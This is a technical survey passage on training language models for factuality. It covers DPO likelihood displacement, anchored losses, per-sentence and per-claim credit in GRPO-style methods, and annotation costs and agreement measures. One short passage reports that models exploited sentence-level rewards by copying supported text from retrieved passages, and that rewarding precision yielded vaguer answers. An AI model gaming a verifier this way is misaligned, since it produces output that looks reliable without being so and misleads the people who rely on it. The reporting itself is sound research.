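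The guarantee covers only one sentence at a time. In the earlier example, both openings are true, but errors usually follow the risky one and rarely follow the safe one. Pairs that contrast a true sentence with a false one never compare the two openings, so a model trained ideally on such pairs would still choose the risky opening half the time. With the same rewards as before, this training would raise the chance of a correct second sentence from 10% to 45% after the risky opening and from 90% to 99% after the safe one. The share of false second sentences would fall from 50% to 28%. The best model for the reward on the whole answer would lower it to 12%, because it would also use the risky opening less often.

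### How both answers can become less probable

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two answers, so it can fall while both become less probable, provided the rejected answer falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the chosen answer's probability likelihood displacement. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, a small DPO step changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

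$$g_w \cdot (g_w - g_l) = \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l .$$

The first term pushes the chosen answer up. The second measures how much pushing the rejected answer down also pushes the chosen one down. When the answers are nearly identical, the two terms are about equal, and a small difference between them decides whether the chosen answer rises or falls. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 1.2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. The chosen answer changes by $1 - 1.08 = -0.08$ and the rejected one by $1.08 - 1.44 = -0.36$. Both fall, but the gap between them grows by 0.28, so the loss decreases.

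The lost probability has to go to other text. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing the token's vector with the model's internal state. Training on a pair of single tokens moves that state towards the chosen token's vector and away from the rejected token's vector. If the tokens are similar, the parts their vectors share cancel, and the remaining direction may align better with a third token's vector than with either of theirs.

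For example, suppose a model gives the birth years 1955, 1951 and 1958 probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%. A training step that favours 1955 over 1951 happens to raise the three years' scores by 0.1, 0 and 0.3. The new probabilities are about 46%, 8% and 45%. The model has become more likely to write 1955 relative to 1951, but also more likely to write 1958, which is also wrong.

Razin and colleagues found such shifts even when they trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. In a more realistic experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, but the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

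Sharing many words doesn't by itself predict displacement. On general preference data, the number of edits separating two answers was a poor guide, although such data probably contain few pairs with only one small edit. A better predictor was the CHES score, which uses the model's internal states. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums of these states over the two answers, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2 ,$$

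and higher scores went with larger falls in the chosen answer's probability.

Correcting an answer by deleting a false claim avoids teaching unfamiliar facts, but judging by the formula, it may make displacement more likely than adding a true claim would. Suppose the rejected answer is the chosen one plus a false sentence at the end, whose states add up to $E$. Then $H_l = H_w + E$, and the score is $H_w \cdot E$. This is usually positive, since over 99% of such products were positive for Llama-3-8B in the data that Razin and colleagues examined. If the chosen answer has the extra sentence instead, the score is usually negative.

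CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO on their stepwise edits could end in "catastrophic degeneration". They mention likelihood displacement as a known risk when the answers in a pair are very similar, but don't establish that it caused the degeneration.

### DPO-Positive and anchored preference optimization

DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. Its margin is

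$$m = \beta\bigl(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\rho(y_w))\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) traces the method to the observation that DPO can reduce accuracy when two answers differ by only a few edits. Once $\rho(y_w)$ is negative, the chosen answer's gradient counts $1+\lambda$ times. In the numerical example above, its change becomes $1 + \lambda - 1.08$, so any $\lambda$ above 0.08 reverses the fall. The penalty protects only the answer's total, however. A corrected birth year could still lose probability if the unchanged words around it gained enough.

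A simpler remedy is to add a term to the loss that directly raises the chosen answer's probability, as Meta did for Llama 3. Razin and colleagues found that this prevented the fall in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than the added term did.

Anchored preference optimization, or APO, controls the direction of each answer separately. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, propose two versions. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ as the implicit rewards of the two answers,

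$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits data where the chosen answers are better than what the model usually writes. When they are worse, APO-down is more suitable, and it lowers the probability of both answers but lowers the rejected one's more.

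At the start of training, APO-zero pushes in the same direction as DPO, so the chosen answer's probability can still fall early on. APO-zero's advantage comes later, when the rewards have fallen. If they are −1 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one, its upward push on the chosen answer is over four times as strong as its downward push on the rejected one. In DPO the two pushes always have equal weight.

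D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the losses on pairs in which GPT-4-turbo had revised an answer by Llama-3-8B-Instruct with as few changes as possible. They compared these with pairs whose chosen answer GPT-4-turbo had written from scratch, and with pairs of Llama's own answers that GPT-4-turbo had ranked. The table shows the largest change in accuracy, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before this training, the model scored 41.45%.

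| Pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and its revision | 0.55 | 7.65 | −1.05 |
| Llama's answer and a separate GPT-4-turbo answer | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |
| Two Llama answers, ranked | 4.00 | 4.65 | 3.65 |

The chosen answers in the first two rows both come from a stronger model, so the difference between the rows is evidence that small edits work better than separate answers. The exact numbers are optimistic because each comes from whichever of 18 checkpoints scored best on the test itself. APO-zero's mean gain on revised answers was 2.93 points. On a later version of the test, DPO's best gain on revised answers was 5.05 points, close to APO-zero's 5.95.

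In CH-Wang and colleagues' validation tests, by contrast, APO-down was the best of four losses for every kind of edited pair. A likely reason is that their model revised its own answers after fine-tuning on the final versions, so most chosen answers in the stepwise pairs were intermediate drafts, worse than what the model could already write. That fits D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' rule for choosing between the two losses. But APO-down doesn't guarantee that collapse won't happen, because once the chosen answer's probability has fallen far, the remaining gradient has the same direction as DPO's.

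### Whether the model would write the edited text itself

An edit can produce a good answer that the model would almost never write. Llama-3 assigned the GPT-4-turbo revisions a low probability before training, and they were still less probable than the original answers afterward, even though DPO's implicit rewards correctly ranked the revisions above the originals.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) argues that DPO can never learn a chosen answer whose probability under the reference model is close to zero. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) repeats the argument and adds that such an answer's implicit reward goes to infinity and its gradient vanishes. Taken strictly, the argument doesn't apply to ordinary language models, because they give every text some probability. A pair with such a chosen answer also starts training with the same weight as any other pair.

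A weaker version of the argument does hold. Suppose a corrected sentence starts with a probability of $10^{-40}$ and training raises its log-ratio to 30, which makes it about $10^{13}$ times as probable. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the rejected sentence's probability is unchanged, the margin is 3, and the pair's weight in DPO training has fallen to less than a tenth of its initial value. But the correction's probability is still only about $10^{-27}$, so the model will practically never write it in that form. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) similarly reports that a model's main hallucinations remain highly probable after training on text from other sources.

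The benefit of training on the model's own text varies. In mathematics, *3D-Properties* (2024) found DPO most stable and most accurate when the model had written both answers. But when Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 reword both sentences of every SENTINEL pair, the hallucination rate rose only from 4.3% to 4.8%. The rewording did more damage to general ability, removing most of the small gain from training. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results show that text from another model can work well with a suitable loss.

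One solution is to fine-tune the model on the corrected answers before preference training, so that they are no longer improbable. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* recommends this, and CH-Wang and colleagues did the same. They also had the original model write the edits, hoping it could learn to produce them unaided. Its prompt contained the source document both when it answered and when it edited, so it had the facts it needed each time, unlike a model writing a biography from memory.

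APEFT and SENTINEL avoid the problem by taking both sides of each pair from the model's own samples, but they need at least one correct sample. If a model gives the wrong birth year every time, there is no correct sample to prefer, and the error stays unless a correction comes from outside or the model learns to leave the year out.

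## Claim-level and sentence-level credit in online reinforcement learning

DPO normally learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, a checker scores them, and each update uses the latest scores. This avoids stale data, but a single score for a whole answer creates the same credit problem as a whole-answer preference label.

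### One advantage for every token

Most recent methods modify group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek introduced for mathematics. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, often eight, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $R_i$. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Training then pushes the probability of every token in the answer up or down in proportion to $A_i$. The older algorithm PPO trains a second network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward at each token. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory but gives every token in an answer the same credit.

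Suppose a group consists of answers A and B from the earlier example, which have four and two correct sentences out of five, and two more answers, C and D, which have three each. If the reward is the share of correct sentences, the rewards are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so A has an advantage of 1.41, B has −1.41, and C and D have zero. GRPO therefore reinforces the false sentence A5 as strongly as the four true sentences in A, and penalizes the true sentences B1 and B2 as strongly as B's errors. It gets no training signal from the ten sentences in C and D.

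A stricter reward, 1 for an answer without errors and 0 otherwise, would give all four answers the same score and produce no update. Errors are common enough for this to matter. Li and colleagues found that 94.7% of groups of eight answers to their financial questions included at least one answer with a hallucination, even though hallucinated tokens made up less than 3% of an average answer.

### Rewards at the ends of sentences

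Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, placed separate rewards within an answer before GRPO existed. Annotators marked the errors in answers to questions that came with reference passages, and three reward models learned from these marks. One judges the relevance of each clause, one the factuality of each sentence, and one the completeness of the whole answer. Each reward goes to the last token of the segment it concerns. The total reward at token $t$ is

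$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[t = T_j^k]\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $T_j^k$ is the last token of segment $j$ for reward model $k$, and $w_k$ is that model's weight. The factuality reward is 1 for a sentence without errors and −1 otherwise.

Training uses PPO, in which a token's advantage also includes discounted later rewards. A true sentence that tends to lead to errors, such as the one about the composer's studies, can therefore get a negative advantage.

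The researchers trained T5-large, an early Google model, and measured the share of sentences that their factuality model judged free of errors. This share was 74.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 78.1% with a single reward for the whole answer, and 81.6% with the fine-grained rewards. Human annotators checked 200 answers and also found fewer factual errors with the fine-grained rewards.

The two versions also had different reward models, so the 3.5-point lead doesn't show that placement made the difference. The whole-answer model was trained on overall preferences and picked the preferred answer in only 57.2% of pairs, little better than guessing. The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. The weights also affected the factuality score. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 raised it from 76.0% to 86.0%, as answers became longer and took more from the passages.

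An experiment on toxic text better isolates the effect of reward placement. Both versions used the same toxicity scorer, but one gave a single reward at the end, while the other rewarded each sentence based on how much it changed the toxicity score. These changes add up to the complete text's score, apart from a constant, so both versions favor the same texts. They are equivalent in much the same sense as the reward functions in Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues. Sentence rewards still reduced the average toxicity of the worst of four samples further, from 0.192 to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the single reward. Earlier feedback can evidently speed up learning even when it doesn't change which model is best.

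### FSPO and the sign of the advantage

Factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO) brings sentence verdicts into GRPO. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, designed it for models that reason in writing before giving a short answer. A verifier compares each reasoning sentence $z_j$ with evidence from Wikipedia and returns $f_j = 1$ if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither. The reward for the whole output is the average of these verdicts, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. FSPO computes $A_i$ from this reward and then corrects its sign for each sentence:

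$$\hat A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} |A_i| & \text{if } f_j = 1, \\ -|A_i| & \text{if } f_j = -1, \\ A_i & \text{if } f_j = 0. \end{cases}$$

In the example, FSPO would correctly push A5 down and B1 and B2 up. C and D would still provide no training signal, because changing the sign of a zero advantage leaves it at zero. Li and Ng write that a supported or contradicted sentence always produces a non-zero gradient, but this is false when the answer's reward equals the group's average.

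They trained on 2,000 questions that require combining several facts and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA, and its accuracy on HaluEval's question-answering task from 48.0% to 83.0%. In the HaluEval task, the model chooses the correct one of two answers, so it did no better than chance before training, and some of the gain may come from learning the format.

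The relevant ablation uses GRPO with the same combined reward but one shared advantage. FSPO scored higher than this ablation on HaluEval and mathematics throughout training, although the paper shows this only in curves for one model.

Later comparisons by other groups are less favourable to FSPO. When Xie and colleagues trained two models of three billion parameters, FSPO did worse on average than GRPO with no factuality reward. Li and colleagues used the same verifier to compare FSPO with a version of GRPO that rewards the share of correct claims. On the financial questions, 59.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers contained no false claims after training with FSPO, compared with 91.7% after GRPO. But 82.0% of the answers kept enough information with FSPO, compared with 51.1% with GRPO, so FSPO scored slightly higher on the combined Q-Score.

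FSPO's formula may explain why its answers are informative but contain many errors. It gives every supported sentence a positive push, even in the worst answer of the group, and answers usually contain far more supported than contradicted text, so the total push favours stating more. BALTO's variant with a fixed reward for each true token, described earlier, also produced informative answers with many errors.

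### FARCA and doubtful verdicts

FARCA, by Xie and colleagues, changes FSPO by applying each verdict only to the words that express the claim and by giving less weight to verdicts that look unreliable.

The verifier first gives a claim a support score $h$ between 0 and 1, which FARCA rescales to $r = 2h - 1$. FARCA then removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. If $r$ changes by $\Delta$, the verdict's weight is

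$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - 0.16}{0.2}\right),$$

where 0.16 was the median change on a calibration set. The idea is that a verdict which stays the same without its main evidence probably rests on the claim's wording. In a pilot study with three verifiers, verdicts with a larger $\Delta$ were indeed more often correct. The advantage for the claim's tokens is a mixture of the ordinary one and a corrected one:

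$$\bar A = (1-w)\,A_i + w\,r\,|A_i|.$$

Tokens outside any claim keep $A_i$, and tokens shared by several claims get the average.

The weighting may leave some fabricated claims reinforced. For a clearly false claim in a good answer, $r = -1$ and $\bar A = (1-2w)A_i$, which is negative only if $w$ is above 0.5, or $\Delta$ above 0.16. A fabrication that no passage mentions should get a low score both with and without the most similar sentence. Its $\Delta$ would then be near zero and its weight about 0.31, so training would still make the claim more likely, at 38% of the original strength. FARCA reversed the sign of the advantage for 10.7% of claim spans during training.

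The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval. The last two rows are ablations of FARCA.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| GRPO without factuality reward | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| FSPO | 20.0 | 16.2 |
| FARCA | 25.4 | 20.6 |
| FARCA, claim signals averaged over each sentence | 24.4 | – |
| FARCA, all verdicts fully trusted | 24.4 | – |

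The reliability weights added about one point, as much as claim-level placement did, despite the problem with fabrications. This gain is small but may be more than chance, because varying the constant 0.2 across three runs changed the result by only 0.16 points. Claim-level placement had its largest effect on HalluQA, where the difference was 1.8 points, or about eight of the 450 questions.

The mathematics results are a reason for caution about FARCA's factuality results. With the Qwen model, FARCA scored 63.2% on MATH-500, compared with 53.2% for GRPO on the same data and 54.8% for GRPO on mathematics alone. But FARCA also uses ordinary GRPO for mathematics problems. Either FARCA's training on the 2,000 factual questions greatly improved the model's mathematics, or the runs differed in some other way that could also have affected factuality.

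### A cost per claim, but one reward per output

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, have the model reason first and then list its claims, each with a confidence score. A final step writes the answer from the list and can leave out claims with low confidence. The factuality reward for a list of $N$ claims is

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - 0.6),$$

where $z_k$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a false one. An output that breaks the format, or that fails checks on relevance and consistency, gets −1 instead. A correct claim adds 0.4 and a false one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim pays off on average only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct.

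The reward counts claims, but all claims in an output share one advantage, whether they are true or false. If answers A to D were such lists, their rewards would be 1, −1, 0 and 0, and their advantages would be the same as in ordinary GRPO. Training would still make A5 more likely, along with the true claims in A. A mask gives zero advantage to the confidence scores and the reasoning about confidence, but this only separates claim text from confidence text.

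The mask is meant to keep factuality training from distorting the confidence scores. When Liu and Wang rewarded accuracy and well-calibrated confidence together in one GRPO run, about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. They attribute this to the coarse reward signal, since reward differences between outputs depended mostly on which claims were correct and very little on how well confidence matched correctness. They therefore teach confidence in an earlier stage, using DPO pairs that isolate it by keeping the claims the same, much as single-fact pairs isolate one fact.

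The table shows the percentage of correct claims after each stage, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Stage | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and relevance training | 78.1 | 83.7 | 49.2 |
| Confidence pairs added | 82.5 | 89.8 | 64.7 |
| Factuality reward added | 84.4 | 90.2 | 65.9 |

The confidence pairs account for most of the improvement, and the factuality reward adds only 0.4 to 1.9 points. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the mask either. The final scores are well above the 77.1, 79.4 and 47.1 of *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which uses a whole-answer reward, but they are not fully comparable because an outside extractor produced that model's claims, while this model listed its own. Giving each listed claim its own advantage would be an easy extension, since the output is already divided into claims.

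### Advantages without an answer-level score

FSPO and FARCA still take the size of each advantage from the whole answer, but BALTO, by Li and colleagues, doesn't. If an answer has $N^-$ false tokens and $N^+$ true ones, BALTO gives each false token an advantage of −1 and each true token an advantage of $N^-/N^+$, so the advantages in an answer add up to zero. For example, in an answer with three false tokens and 60 true ones, each true token gets 0.05. Every token in an answer without errors gets an advantage of zero, which removes the incentive to pad the answer with safe claims.

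Li and colleagues compared BALTO with a version of GRPO that rewards the share of correct claims, using two Qwen3 models and three benchmarks. BALTO's share of answers without false claims was 0.8 to 11.0 points higher, and its Q-Score was 2.1 to 13.5 points higher. The verifier used in training also produced these scores. A separate judge preferred BALTO's answers in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, which tested the smaller model on financial questions, it preferred GRPO's answers 57.7% of the time.

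The paper also proves that BALTO's updates are less noisy than GRPO's if four times the average of $(N^-)^2$ is below the length of the answer in tokens. With 2.8% false tokens, this condition holds only for answers of up to about 330 tokens. BALTO's updates may still be less noisy for longer answers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, instead compare each sentence with all the other sentences in the group. Their method, authored-sentence credit (ASC), is for answers based on retrieved passages. A sentence earns a credit $c_s$ of up to 1, depending on how sure the checker is that the passages support it. It earns nothing if the model copied it from the passages or if it merely restates the question. Its advantage is

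$$a_s = \frac{c_s - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the credits of all sentences in all answers to the prompt. In the four-answer example, 12 of the 20 sentences are true, so $\mu = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.49$. Every true sentence gets 0.82 and every false one −1.22, whichever answer it is in.

The next table shows each method applied to that group, assuming that verdicts are correct, sentences are equally long and contain one claim each, there is no copying, and errors affect every token of a false sentence. FARCA appears twice, once with a high reliability weight and once with a low one.

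| Method | A, true | A, false | B, true | B, false | C and D, true | C and D, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.41 | **1.41** | **−1.41** | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost per claim | 1.41 | **1.41** | **−1.41** | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| FSPO | 1.41 | −1.41 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| FARCA, $w = 0.7$ | 1.41 | −0.57 | 0.57 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| FARCA, $w = 0.31$ | 1.41 | **0.54** | **−0.54** | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |
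| BALTO | 0.25 | −1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.67 | −1 |
| ASC | 0.82 | −1.22 | 0.82 | −1.22 | 0.82 | −1.22 |

Bold marks a push in the wrong direction. Only BALTO and ASC learn from C and D.

Pham and colleagues also ran one of the cleanest tests of the unit of credit, keeping ASC's sentence credits and checker but going back to one advantage per answer. The share of unsupported sentences among those Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself rose from 2.9% to 4.0%, averaged over five collections of questions, and it rose on four of the five. The number of supported sentences also rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.3 per answer, so the shared advantage produced somewhat longer but less reliable answers.

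Sentence-level credit did not stop the models from exploiting the reward. Without the tests for copying and empty sentences, a sentence-level reward led all four models to copy more than they had before training, on every collection. Copied sentences are almost always supported, so scoring sentences individually rewards copying more reliably.

Like masks and sentence labels, BALTO and ASC ignore what a true sentence leads to. PPO counts the rewards that follow the sentence, and whole-answer GRPO can learn, though slowly, to avoid risky openings. None of these papers measures how much harm it does to ignore these later effects.

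### Finding the relevant tokens without labels

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, train models with several rewards at once, such as one for a database query's format and one for its result. For each reward, the model processes its answer again with and without the information that the reward depends on, such as the correct query. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change most between the two passes get a larger share of that reward's advantage. With a seven-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 73.2% accuracy on database queries, compared with 71.6% when each advantage was spread evenly across tokens.

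Zhai and colleagues did not test their method on factuality, where it could reinforce errors. The method could use a reference passage to detect a wrong birth year, because the passage would sharply change the model's prediction at that token. But the method's weights are always positive, so they can't change whether a token is reinforced or discouraged. If the reward is the share of correct claims, the wrong year in an otherwise good answer would be reinforced most strongly. A reward that is negative for any answer with an error would avoid this, but it would not distinguish between answers when all of them contain errors.

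### Fresh answers compared with stored pairs

Fresh answers suit factuality training because they contain the model's current errors. FactAlign samples new answers in each round for the same reason. In experiments by Li and colleagues, 41.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions were free of false claims after DPO with whole-answer pairs, compared with 91.7% after whole-answer GRPO. Fresh answers may not explain the whole difference, because the experiments compared two complete training procedures and used DPO only as a baseline. No one has compared Mask-DPO with BALTO or ASC on the same questions with the same checker.

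Online training has to run a verifier during training, but it doesn't necessarily need more verdicts than offline training. FARCA uses 2,000 factual questions with six outputs each, or 12,000 reasoning texts, while Mask-DPO labelled about 257,000 answers before training. Online training does have to wait for each batch of verdicts. A second run with other settings also needs new verdicts, whereas stored labels can be reused across many runs. FARCA also calls GPT-4o to extract the claims and runs its verifier twice on each claim.

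FSPO, FARCA, BALTO and ASC all keep verification manageable by using training questions that come with reference passages, so the verifier doesn't have to search. Open-ended biographies would require a search for almost every claim. The number of updates also matters. Amatya and colleagues trained for only 400 steps with a whole-answer factuality reward and obtained roughly a tenth of the published gains. Because the model adapts to the verifier at every update, it can also learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* found that directly rewarding precision led to less detailed and less relevant answers.

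## What fine-grained annotation costs and how far annotators agree

Stored labels and fresh verdicts both cost money. A published price may be for annotating an answer or for producing a usable training signal, such as a preference pair or a sentence label. Mask-DPO labels 32 answers to get one pair. At the $4 per answer that Min and colleagues paid for human checking, each pair would cost $128 and the full training set about a million dollars. Low-priced labels are no use if they are arbitrary, so it also matters how often two annotators give the same text the same label.

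### Marking disliked text and checking every claim

CH-Wang and colleagues, who built preference pairs by rewriting disliked spans, timed their annotators. Ranking two answers took 419 seconds on average. Ranking them, marking liked and disliked spans, and explaining why took 455 seconds, 9% longer. The researchers suggest that ranking already requires annotators to read both answers closely and think about their reasons, so recording those reasons adds little work.

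The extra 36 seconds is surprisingly little time for annotators to mark about ten spans per pair and tick about 40 boxes to explain them. It leaves less than four seconds per span, so marking presumably replaced some of the deliberation that goes into a plain ranking. The marks were also coarse, averaging about 80 words per span based on the paper's totals, which is usually several sentences.

Checking facts takes longer than marking dislikes. Min and colleagues paid annotators $15 to $25 an hour, so the $4 they spent on each biography of 110 to 155 words bought roughly 10 to 16 minutes. At the same wages, CH-Wang and colleagues' procedure would cost about $1.00 to $1.60 per answer. Someone marking dislikes can stop after a handful of spans and mostly relies on their own reaction, while Min and colleagues' annotators had to look for evidence in Wikipedia and give a verdict on each of 26 to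 41 claims. Min and colleagues kept the cost down by having InstructGPT draft the list of claims and having each annotator check three biographies of the same person together.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* reports a lower price of $2 for a paragraph with 21 claims, or about 10 cents per claim, compared with 10 to 15 cents for Min and colleagues. Annotators finished a paragraph in three to five minutes, or 9 to 14 seconds per claim, which left little time to search for evidence.

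Wu and colleagues made checking easier by giving workers the relevant passages. The workers spent about six minutes on each question and earned $1.65, whether they marked errors in one answer or ranked four answers. Those who marked errors also noted missing information and wrote a corrected answer, so marking alone should cost less.

| Source | Task | Minutes per answer | Price per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
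| Wu and colleagues | rank four answers | 1.5 | $0.41 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | rank two answers and mark spans | 3.8 | $1.00–1.60 (estimate) |
| Wu and colleagues | mark and correct errors, passages supplied | 6 | $1.65 |
| *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* | check 21 claims | 3–5 | $2 |
| Min and colleagues | check 26–41 claims | 10–16 (estimate) | $4 |

### The price of a training signal

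Fine-grained annotation appears faster when time is measured per training signal. In CH-Wang and colleagues' procedure, two annotated answers yield an average of 10.4 preference pairs, one from the ranking and one for each disliked span. This works out to 44 seconds per pair instead of 419.

CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs, and their results support this, since training on all the stepwise pairs worked only slightly better than training on about a fifth of them. They describe the benefit of the 9% extra time as a rise in Elo score from 1612 to 1634. But the model that scored 1612 had trained on full rewrites, which needed the same marked spans. The model trained on ranked pairs alone scored 1465, so the marked spans may have helped much more than this comparison suggests.

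Wu and colleagues spent roughly $4,700 on each kind of feedback for about 2,850 training questions. The rankings gave 14,981 pairs without ties, which works out to 31 cents each, though the six pairs from each set of four answers aren't independent. The marked errors gave 15,438 relevance labels and 5,011 sentence labels for factuality, or 23 cents per label. At the same total cost, the factuality labels alone would have come to 94 cents each, but workers would have finished faster with only one kind of error to look for.

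The training method affects the price too, since ASC can learn from every answer it checks, while Mask-DPO discards most of them.

### Machine annotators

Automatic checkers cost far less than people, but their prices vary widely. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared three checkers on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access also judged each claim, and their majority vote served as the correct answer.

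SAFE rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, checks that it is relevant, and by default runs five Google searches for it. BAFE, the researchers' checker, first compares the claim with a Wikipedia page and runs one Google search only if the page doesn't support it. FActScore's automatic estimator uses one Wikipedia page and no web search. The last column below shows what it would cost at each price to label the 257,000 answers that Mask-DPO labelled, assuming answers of similar length.

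| Checker | Price per answer | Minutes per answer | Agreement with people | Price for 257,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore estimator | $0.021 | 0.7 | 70.0% | $5,400 |
| BAFE | $0.067 | 7.2 | 89.3% | $17,000 |
| SAFE | $0.493 | 28.7 | 84.5% | $127,000 |

SAFE costs an eighth of the $4 that human checking cost, but checking 257,000 answers with it would take 14 years unless many checks ran at once. Its extra searches didn't make it more accurate than BAFE. Zhao and colleagues found that the five searches often returned duplicates, and that search snippets lacked context that a full Wikipedia page provides. However, BAFE's own developers ran the test in which it led, and they used only one type of text. The cheapest checker has the most damaging weakness for training, because it rejects true claims that don't appear on the one page it uses.

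Labelling is cheaper still when the evidence is already in the prompt. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) present PsiloQA, a dataset of answers with marked errors in 14 languages. They gave GPT-4o a Wikipedia passage, a question, a correct answer and another model's answer, and had it mark the discrepancies. They estimate that the labelling cost $535, or less than a cent for each of the about 70,000 answers in the finished dataset. The estimate uses prices of $4 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens.

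For comparison, Rykov and colleagues estimate that people labelled the question-answering part of RAGTruth, an earlier dataset, for about $3,000. That estimate is probably too low. At RAGTruth's rate of $25 an hour, $3,000 pays for 120 hours. Two annotators labelled each of the 5,934 answers, so each would have had 36 seconds per answer. Reading alone takes about 40 seconds per answer at 240 words a minute, counting only a sixth of the source text because six answers share it. Using GPT-4o therefore probably saved more than the difference between the two totals.

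Xiao and colleagues, who developed HSA-DPO for image descriptions, put the 2024 cost of 16,000 preference pairs, including the rewritten answers, at $600 with their own detector, $1,600 with GPT-4V and $4,800 with human annotators. That is about 4, 10 and 30 cents per pair. The human figure is again rough. They allow "20 s+" per pair, and at exactly 20 seconds, $4,800 would mean a wage of $54 an hour, more than twice what Min and colleagues paid. Finding and correcting errors probably takes longer, which would make the wage more realistic but the automatic pipeline's speed advantage larger than reported.

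The price of annotation also doesn't determine the quality of the labels. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o chose the more accurate of two long answers 63% of the time with one set-up and 78% with another that differed only in the prompt and in how a program read the verdict.

### One disagreement, seven scores

Two annotators can agree that an answer is wrong and still mark different words. Suppose a 100-word answer about Marie Curie contains one error, in the sentence "She was born in Warsaw and won the Nobel Prize in Literature." One annotator marks only "Literature", and the other marks the six words "won the Nobel Prize in Literature".

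The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that get the same label from both. It can be high by chance. If errors are rare, two annotators who mark almost nothing will agree on almost everything. Kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected if both assigned labels at random at their usual rates,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

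Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also allows for missing labels.

Span overlap, or intersection over union, ignores the text that neither annotator marked. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words (or characters) that the two annotators marked, it is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

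In the example, the first annotator marks one of the answer's 100 words, and the second marks that word and five others. They disagree on five words, so their raw agreement is 95%. The agreement expected by chance is 93.1%, which gives a kappa of 0.27.

| What is compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer contains an error | agree |
| Which sentence contains it | agree |
| Each word, raw agreement | 95% |
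| Each word, kappa | 0.27 |
| Partial-credit F1 | 0.29 |
| Span overlap | 17% |
| Exact span | disagree |

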